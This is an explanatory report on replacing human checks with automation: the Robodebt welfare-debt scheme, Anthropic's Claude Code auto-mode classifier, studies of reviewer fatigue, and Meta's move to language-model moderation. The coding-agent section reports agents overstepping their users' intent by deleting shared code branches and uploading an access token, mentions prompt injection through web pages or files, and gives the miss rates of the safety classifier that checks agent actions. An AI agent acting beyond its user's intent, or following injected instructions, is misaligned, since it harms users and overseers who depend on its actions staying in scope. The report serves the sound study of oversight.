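Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses her job in January can get help in January whatever she earned in October. The tax office's income figure covered whatever period the employer had entered, often the whole year. To estimate fortnightly income, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging.

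Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other thirteen fortnights of the year and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer has recorded her as employed for the full year. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

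The size of her supposed debt depends on the benefit rules. Under simplified rules, the full benefit might be A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 that fortnight.

| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What the software assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

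She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the false overpayments add up to A$5,850 over thirteen fortnights. DHS could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

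An officer under the old process would probably have noticed the mistake. The woman's declarations were on file, and her employer could have confirmed when she left. Like the call screeners in Allegheny County, the officer could check the number against the facts.

### The recipient had to disprove the debt

Under Robodebt, the woman became responsible for checking those facts. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain the mismatch to the department's satisfaction, the software averaged her income and raised the debt. She might have to document pay from five years earlier, although DHS had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed by then, and others were unhelpful.

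DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

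Replying could be just as risky. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and earnings for the period. The woman in the example could honestly confirm that she had earned A$26,000 that year, and DHS would use her answer as the basis for the debt. The debt notice did not explain the calculation, so she would have struggled to find the mistake. If she didn't pay, DHS could cut her current benefits, send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

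Before 2015, officers protected recipients by gathering evidence before they raised a debt. In 2015 DHS also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which officers still handled the cases but skipped much of that work and used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. An officer who divides A$26,000 by 26 gets the same wrong answer as the software. IDM's lawyer was therefore only partly right to sum up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop."

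### How many people, and how much money

From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, when its officers used to review that many files in a year. The last trial beforehand had involved only about 1,000 people. The department had not properly evaluated its pilots or tested the screens on users.

The scheme eventually asserted debts of A$1.7 billion against 453,000 people, according to *Robodebt*, a footnoted page by the Australian Greens political party. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims above 500,000. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reported that the Commission found the scheme had caused at least three suicides.

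TRT World reports that a 2020 settlement comprised more than A$720 million in wrongly claimed debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation. In 2023, the Commission estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost the government a net A$565 million. A second settlement has since added as much as A$548.5 million.

### The warnings inside government

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy, while DHS made the payments. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at DSS advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice warned that averaged debts might be wrong.

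In February 2015 DHS passed part of this on to two ministers in a briefing, which noted DSS's view that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary legislation. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission found the proposal misleading, according to the Law Society Journal.

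A new law would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Commission had no doubt that parliament and the public would have objected. The proposal avoided those objections by leaving out averaging.

By January 2017 newspapers were carrying many reports of people with obviously wrong debts. Australia's main welfare umbrella group had already written to the responsible minister to explain the effects of averaging. Whiteford also gave a warning that year, although he told the ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics.

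The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS sent a new legal opinion, which held that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. It handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. Senior officials then explained the contradiction by claiming that DHS had since given recipients a chance to correct the data, but that chance had been part of the plan from the beginning.

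Some recipients took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-level decisions that rejected income averaging. The scheme continued anyway. Each decision applied to only one person's debt, so the department could comply with it and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention, which suggests that neither happened reliably.

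Welfare officers would have seen the same mistake in file after file, years before a court did. The Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but these would not have helped much, because the managers receiving the reports already had the 2014 advice. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts more weight on a strong culture of ethics and on systems for accountability within institutions. These seem better suited to what went wrong in 2015 and 2017.

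### Who was made to answer

A court case stopped the scheme. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not been enough to establish it. The government could hardly limit that concession to Amato, because the software had treated so many others the same way.

A class action, also begun in 2019, ended without a trial in the 2020 settlement, which the court approved in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* notes that the government also consented to declarations that some of its decisions had not been validly made. Paying compensation did not require anyone to explain how the scheme had come about. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes. Her report of July 2023, eight years after the pilots, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism,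 neither fair nor legal" and explained how it had come about.

The Commission's evidence also helped the victims get more money. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), their lawyers had not seen important documents when the case first settled, and two claimants applied to reopen it in 2024. The court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, in which the government admits no liability. It provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

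About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS, so an equal split would give each of them A$3,800, but actual payments will vary a lot. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid an invalid debt. Anyone who asks for an individual assessment can claim up to A$50,000 for injury, including psychiatric illness. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. The company that funded the lawsuit had planned to ask for A$71.25 million of the compensation and has since gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

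Individual officials have faced much milder consequences. By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their obligations, and it was still investigating seven other people. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* lists sanctions ranging from fines or reprimands to demotion.

Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC declined to investigate in June 2024, saying her inquiry had already covered their conduct, but opened an investigation in April 2025. It published its findings in March 2026, summarised in *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell of DHS had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had done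 so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution over the findings, because the NACC considered the admissible evidence too weak and a criminal court could not use admissions made in its hearings. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the NACC for holding those hearings in private. Both findings concern lies to other parts of government, and nobody has been found corrupt for raising the debts themselves.

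### The law Australia promised

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and algorithms open to scrutiny by independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit the systems. In November 2023 the government said it would consider both recommendations, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

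Almost three years later there is still no such law. On 20 July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework. *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the government has yet to decide which systems the rules will cover, who will enforce them and how people will appeal. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments and generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. OPAX lists the bill as before parliament but gives no date later than its introduction.

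It is often hard to find out which agencies automate their decisions. The information commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to do so and found that only four disclosed it (IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*).

Some newer systems leave officials even less room than the old debt process did. In November 2025 the government made it compulsory to use a tool that decides how much support older people get at home or in care. Human assessors collect the information but can't override the result, even when a person's health has got worse and the tool assigns her less support than before. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors use their professional judgement, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July.

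Another bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" in the national disability insurance scheme, including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that people would find an automated decision harder to challenge. Robodebt's software only did arithmetic, whereas this bill would let software make judgments that officials normally make.

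## Coding agents: an AI classifier takes over the approval of actions

Robodebt replaced welfare officers with a fixed formula. The AI company Anthropic has replaced a human check with an AI reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code, as the displacement claim predicts. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on its user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve nearly every change it made, but an AI classifier now does most of the approving.

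The European and British rules on human involvement mostly don't prevent an AI classifier from approving a coding agent's actions, because a command that deletes a file, for example, isn't a decision about a person.

### Why the agent used to ask

Claude Code by default requested approval for every file it wrote and every shell command it ran, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of the change. A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system that can, for example, delete a folder or copy a database to another machine.

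Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company that show why this caution made sense. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to complete the user's task but went further than the user intended. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

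A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. After a while, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. For users who never saw prompts, switching to the classifier adds a check.

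### What auto mode does

Anthropic offered auto mode as a research preview, then made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. A later version made it the starting mode in terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back to manual approval, and a company's administrators can choose the mode for everyone.

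Some actions, such as reading files and editing code inside the project, run without a check. A classifier, itself a language model, checks the riskier ones before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these could mislead it into a bad decision.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about anything the first one flags. Anthropic found that the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous ones missed to 17%.

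The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. With *c* = 83% and *f* = 0.4% in the earlier formula, the classifier prevents more errors than it adds if more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. It may be worth having even below that rate, since a wrong block usually leads to one retry, while a deletion it misses could destroy a database.

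When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approvals, or stops if it is running with no one to ask. A user who is present has moved from in the loop to on the loop. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic mentions, runs research agents overnight and reviews the finished work in the morning.

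### What a 97% approval rate can show

In its engineering post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many people were clicking reflexively. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, or 99%, and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%. A user who approves 97% has rejected 30 commands, which may include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them.

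The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do push back when asked about the work as a whole. But someone can reject a safe plan because she wants a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people notice danger either.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To measure how often people stop a dangerous command, Anthropic recruited 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the project as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

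The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands one blocked and the other allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

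People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The test probably underestimates how careful a developer is with her own work. The testers weren't using their own code, and had little to lose if a command destroyed something in a test environment. A developer connected to her employer's customer database has much more reason to read the prompt. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while a dangerous command in real work may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what it will affect.

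Anthropic gives no figure for false blocks in this test, for either the testers or the classifier. That is a serious omission, because a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier wasn't rejecting nearly everything, but it comes from a separate test on Anthropic employees' own sessions.

Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement of the new default. It has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more out of agents that can run for hours without stopping. It says business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps a little, but nobody independent has repeated the test.

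These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but the gap is very large. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' success rate, the testers would catch only about 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figures also don't measure how often such harm occurs in sessions generally.

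Anthropic also paid an outside evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, to test its recent models in auto mode. None of the firm's 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". He points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

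### Would it help to add a person after the classifier?

The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If a person then checked everything it allowed and caught 13.6% of its misses, the combined miss rate would be 11% × 86.4%, or about 9.5%. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, she would stop about 15 more, but she would have to go back to reading a prompt for every action the classifier allowed.

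That calculation assumes that people and the classifier miss commands independently, but the table suggests that they don't. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the misses were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Together, the testers and the classifier would have missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. A second AI classifier might also miss some of the same commands as the first, since models can share errors.

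Even 10.4% may be optimistic, because the testers had not been told that a classifier had already cleared the command. A user in auto mode would know this, and automation bias would make her more likely to click "approve".

A better argument for involving the user is that she knows what she meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Like the call screeners in Allegheny County, the user has information that the automated system lacks. The testers had less of it because they were working on someone else's project. A few well-chosen questions about irreversible actions could therefore catch errors that hundreds of routine prompts would not.

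Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks is a rough version of this. The user then reviews the actions that the classifier flagged most, when she has seen few prompts and is presumably less tired. But even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

### Repairing the human check instead

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same fatigue but want developers and employers to support the person who oversees the agent. They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to coding agents and other AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to do her own job while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

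The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop, though it doesn't measure it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, oversimplified plans, which users would then approve with even less thought.

Among the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are:

- **Friction.** The user records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
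- **Planted errors.** The employer inserts known mistakes into the agent's output, and a user who misses them gets a break, retraining or other work.
- **Rotation.** People move between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still judge it.

They also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the output gets approved. That would be a large change for coding agents, because the person who approves the commands is usually the one who wants the task finished.

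Anthropic gave each person a planted-error test once. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers run such tests regularly and use the results to help the overseer. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data in performance reviews.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that the cognitive effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The distinction between search engines and agents is convincing. The evidence for lasting cognitive damage is weaker, since some of it consists of developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing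 essays.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they share Green's worry about explanations and add that no screen design can fix exhausting work schedules.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to build agents that reliably do what people want. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. It also argues that training on users' ratings is unlikely to produce them, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make users less sceptical.

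Anthropic's figures raise a somewhat different objection from these, which is that a separate classifier may check commands better than even a well-supported person. The paper doesn't test its remedies, and the medical experiments described earlier gave mixed evidence on one of them, having people answer before they see the AI's advice. The remedies would have to improve people's performance enormously to match the classifier on commands like those in Anthropic's test.

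The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving a person's attention for decisions that need judgment and letting them review related work in a complete batch. A developer in auto mode does something similar if she reads the agent's plan at the start and finds the time to read the finished code at the end.

### More code than people can review

A colleague usually reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. After ten months, that number had roughly doubled.

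The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89. By the end there were about 310, of which people reviewed roughly 211. Reviewers were handling more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person looked at had grown about ninefold, from 11 to roughly 99. AI had created more work for reviewers but had also taken over part of their job, which someone counting only human reviews could miss.

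The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without a comment. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting, but He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer gave twice as many of these approvals as before and no more reviews with comments.

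The shift did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also caution that the company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit what developers could spend on the tools, so its experience may not be typical.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the developers who compared their reviews with those before AI, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up, although this may be because those with the most to review were more likely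 to try it.

But 71% said that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as design and whether a change was needed. These reviewers now do different work within the same job, and they may be more useful doing it. This work also requires the code's author to understand the change. Among reviewers who made a comparison with the past, 49% said that authors were unable to explain their own code more often than before, while 26% said less often. One reviewer complained of "zero responsibility on the authors".

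### Who answers for a command the classifier allowed?

Suppose a freelance developer leaves Claude Code in auto mode, and the classifier allows a command that deletes her client's database. She never sees the command, and rebuilding the database costs $40,000.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscriptions, make her responsible for "all Actions" the service takes on her behalf. She has also agreed not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. Auto mode is hard to reconcile with that clause because it is meant to let actions run without her confirmation, and confirming a deletion afterwards is of little use.

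Anthropic provides the service "as is" and limits its total liability to the larger of $100 and what she paid in the previous six months. If she pays $100 a month, she can recover at most $600, and only if she has a valid claim. She must also cover Anthropic's costs if her client sues Anthropic over her use of the service. According to the terms, some countries' laws do not allow all of these exclusions, so a consumer there may be able to recover more.

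A business gets somewhat different terms but bears much the same responsibility. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer decides where human review of the output is appropriate and is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against other people's intellectual property claims. For most other losses, each side's liability is capped at 12 months of fees and excludes lost profits and lost data. The customer would therefore bear most of the loss from a deleted database.

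Within the business, the employer has a weak case for blaming the developer. Garner Health, another customer Anthropic mentions, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. If the classifier there allowed a harmful command, it would make more sense to question whoever chose that setting and decided what the agent could access. The company could more easily blame a developer who had approved the command by hand, although most people in that position in Anthropic's test approved the dangerous command.

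Anthropic has the most control over the classifier. It wrote the default rules, knows how often the classifier fails in tests and can change it for every user. Yet its contracts leave most of the cost of a failure with customers, who can adjust some of the rules but didn't build the system. The liability clauses deal only with money, so they don't oblige Anthropic to explain to the freelancer why the classifier allowed the deletion. Her client never agreed to these terms and could try to sue Anthropic directly, but he would need a legal basis for holding it responsible.

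## Content moderation at Meta: language models take over human review

Meta is replacing much of its human review of Facebook and Instagram posts with large language models. Users had no say in the change and can't choose to go back to human review, whereas a developer who distrusts Claude Code's classifier can go back to approving commands herself.

### What reviewers did before

Meta had automated most removals long before it turned to language models. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, describes three kinds of technology: limits on posting speed that stop bots, matching software that finds copies of material Meta has already banned, and AI classifiers that look for new violations. The classifiers can remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. Human reviewers also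 handle reports from users.

Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in those six months, 81% of them automatically. The share varied a lot with the rule.

| Type of violation | Items removed | Removed automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
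| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

People did most of the moderation of posts whose meaning depends on context, such as "I'm going to kill you", which can be a threat from a stalker or a joke from a sister.

Most of these people were contract workers. Meta used tens of thousands of them in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supplied these workers. Users could appeal, and Meta's own policy staff wrote the rules.

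### What Meta has moved to AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out which tasks people will still do.

| Stage | What has changed |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | Language models join the older classifiers |
| First review of flagged or reported posts | Language models take over a growing share |
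| Explaining a removal to the user | An AI support assistant can do this and show the options for appeal |
| Appeal over a removed post | Users can still appeal, but this isn't among Meta's examples of decisions that people keep |
| Appeal over a disabled account | People still make the final decision |
| Reports to the police | People still decide |
| Writing rules, training and testing models | Meta's experts still do this |

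In June 2026, the Financial Times reported on the extent to which language models had replaced human review at Meta. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models had taken over roughly half of human review requests, and Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder says the models reached the halfway mark in 2025, whereas Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives half as the level in June 2026.

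Hutchinson's headline also wrongly presents the 90% as a share of staff. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests take 30 seconds each and the other 100 take ten minutes each. Automating the 900 would remove 90% of the requests but only 31% of the working time.

Meta promises to let AI lead only after it has consistently beaten the existing systems in all tests, including comparisons with Meta's most experienced reviewers. According to The Decoder, one insider thought there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A good test result for one model is weak evidence about another, so Meta would have to repeat the tests with Muse Spark.

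The models learn from reviewers' past decisions. As slang and rules change, Meta will need new decisions to train on, either from people or from other AI models.

### Fewer mistakes, or more?

Meta claims that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more real violations. But staff told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have half the staff they used to, and one employee tried to reach teams and found that they no longer existed. Even people with a contact inside Meta struggle to find someone who can fix a mistake.

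These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, who may resent losing colleagues but would also be among the first to see a real problem. Neither the employees nor Meta has given outsiders much evidence to check. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the 13% and 10% figures come from internal tests, with no published method or list of languages and no independent verification.

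In August 2026, Katie Paul of Reuters reported that Meta had an internal plan, Project OT, to replace much of its work with AI agents and cut many teams by as much as 60% (The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*). Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce in May but dropped a second wave. Internal data reportedly showed that the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity gains (Arise News). This reporting makes the staff's description of depleted teams more plausible. It isn't evidence that the moderation models are bad, because Project OT covered the whole company and an appeals team can be too small even when the model is good.

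The best evidence in Meta's favour is its precision, the share of removals that were correct, which it has published since late 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the removed posts, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). They should have fallen if the language models were doing serious damage to moderation everywhere.

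These precision figures still imply many mistakes. If one in ten of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU was wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.4 million items there in six months. Precision also covers only the posts that Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure the violations that Meta missed.

### What an average can hide

Meta and its staff could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100,000 decisions and get 10% wrong in every language, and a model makes the same decisions with 13% fewer mistakes.

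| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely used languages | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 6,700 (7.4%) |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| **All languages** | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 8,700 (8.7%) |

Mistakes could double for everyone who posts in a less common language even if the average improves by 13%. This example is hypothetical, but Meta's own results suggest that performance is uneven. In an early test on sexual solicitation, its AI made over 60% fewer mistakes than the review teams. If that figure is comparable with the 13% average, the improvement must be below 13% elsewhere, and the AI may be worse than people in some areas.

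Meta also stresses that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. A model that covers Amharic can process posts in it, but could still misjudge, say, a third of them.

The number of decisions also matters. If the 13% is a rate, and the model removes 15% more posts than people did, the total number of wrongful removals stays about the same. Staff complain, according to Infobae, that AI works so much faster than a person that each flaw reaches more users. A single model can also repeat the same mistake in every country at once, whereas different reviewers make different mistakes. Something similar happened in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta doesn't say whether the bug was in a language model.

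To settle the dispute, an outsider would need:

- results by language, country and rule, with the number of decisions in each
- separate counts of wrongful removals and missed violations
- the method for choosing the test posts, and who decided the right answers
- the success rate of appeals, split by whether a person or a model made the first decision

Ideally, independent speakers of each language would also label a random sample of posts, including ones Meta left up, without knowing Meta's decisions.

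It matters that people do at least some of this labelling. In March, Meta announced that it would use AI to help estimate how much banned content remains on its platforms, starting with its next reports. In the next report, Meta attributed a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, to language models. The improvement may be real, but the count would also fall if a model overlooked certain pictures and a similar model did the counting.

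### The European rule on complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets Meta automate its first decision on a post but not fully automate its handling of complaints. Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal complaints system and to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Unlike under the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions about individuals, a user doesn't have to show that losing the post affected her significantly.

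The rule protects her only if employees actually check the model's answers to complaints. An employee who clicks "confirm" every ten seconds would be supervising in name only, as Cigna's doctors were when they reviewed claims.

Platforms must also publish transparency reports. Facebook's lists removals by rule and how many were automatic, so outsiders can tell that people used to do most of the work on threats and harassment. Facebook also discloses that people reviewed all of the roughly 650,000 legal notices (users' claims that something was illegal) in the first half of 2025. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language. That should help in a dispute about Polish or Greek posts, but the company measures its own accuracy, and the requirement doesn't cover Amharic or Burmese.

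If the complaint fails, a user in the EU can go to an independent dispute body. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Most of those concerned Facebook or Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down its decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
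| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Like the reversal rate for insurance appeals, this figure doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions. It also doesn't measure how well language models moderate content, because the cases cover several platforms and both human and automated decisions.

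The 7,378 defaults are the bigger problem. The Centre can't judge content it hasn't seen, and its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win by default and remain banned. Over 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the Centre received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It also doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. Its decisions take 65 days on average, which is too late for a post about an election the following week.

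### The Oversight Board

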